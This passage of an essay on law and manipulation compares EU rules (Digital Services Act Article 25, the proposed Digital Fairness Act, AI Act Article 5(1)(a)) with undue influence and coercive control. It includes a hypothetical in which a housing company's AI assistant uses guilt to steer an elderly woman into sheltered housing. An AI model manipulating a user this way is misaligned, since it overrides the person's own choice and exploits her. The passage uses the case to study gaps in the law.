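But it applies only to transactions. Rosa might get a court to cancel her tenancy or return her house, but not to stop her daughter from deciding whom Rosa has lunch with. Cancelling the tenancy would also leave the daughter's power over Rosa intact, and she could use it again the following week.

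### European rules on manipulative design

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) describes its Article 25 as a general ban on certain interface designs. A platform's design must not deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This is close to London and Heidari's concern because the rule depends on the effect on the person's choice, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that the user suffered any further harm.

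The ban leaves out practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. It also applies only to services that share users' content with the public, so a private chatbot may fall outside it.

It may also be hard to enforce. Mohanlal (2025), in a study for the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom, found that Facebook's design made it extremely complicated for users to delete their accounts. By December 2026, the European Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases under the Act as a whole, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The Commission fined X partly because its blue check marks misled users about which accounts it had verified. The Commission says it moves carefully because its decisions have to stand up in court.

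In November 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. According to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*, it would stop free trials from turning into paid subscriptions unless the user actively confirmed. Companies would have to let people cancel online in a few steps and turn off features that encourage compulsive use. These remedies are well chosen because they make leaving easier and keep companies from profiting from people's inertia. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

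The EU's AI Act is stricter about what a regulator has to prove. Germany's network regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, explains that the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation are meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to mere tools, which is close to Kant's idea. But under Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal only if all of the following are true:

- the AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
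- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, but no authority had announced any enforcement when the forum reviewed it about six months later.

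### Domination without measurable harm

Suppose a housing company's AI assistant uses guilt to persuade Rosa to move into sheltered housing when she would otherwise have chosen a flat. The assistant manipulates her, impairs her decision and changes what she does. But she ends up in a safe, comfortable home that is only slightly worse for her than the flat. A regulator would struggle to call this significant harm, so the practice may well be legal under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act.

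The Act's wording makes it difficult to argue that losing control over such an important choice is itself a significant harm. The Act requires both an impaired decision and significant harm, and the second requirement would add nothing if every impaired decision met it. A better argument is that, according to the Act's introductory text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, harm can accumulate over time. An assistant that caused Rosa small losses by steering many of her decisions over several years might therefore be covered.

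The table compares the main rules, including the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour.

| Rule | What it covers | Is proof of harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive AI systems | Yes: significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The design of online platforms | No, but the design must deceive, manipulate or materially impair free and informed decisions |
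| Undue influence | Contracts and gifts | Not if the person proves actual undue influence; otherwise the transaction must call for an explanation |
| Controlling or coercive behaviour | Intimate and family relationships | Yes: a serious effect on the victim, such as fear of violence |

Legislators have good reasons to ban influence only when it causes harm. Much ordinary advertising tries to get people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't, and a ban on all of it would give regulators enormous discretion. Harm is also easier to prove than what someone would have chosen without the influence.

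The requirement is least suitable for the most complete forms of domination. A woman who has learned to want whatever her husband wants may be healthy, comfortable and unafraid. If she signs nothing and he uses no AI system or platform, none of these four rules is likely to help her. To change that, the law would have to let officials question contented people about their marriages and decide whether their values were really their own. That would give officials a dangerous power over the people they were trying to protect. The law would probably do better to make sure she has her own money, a right to leave and somewhere to go, in case she ever wants something different.
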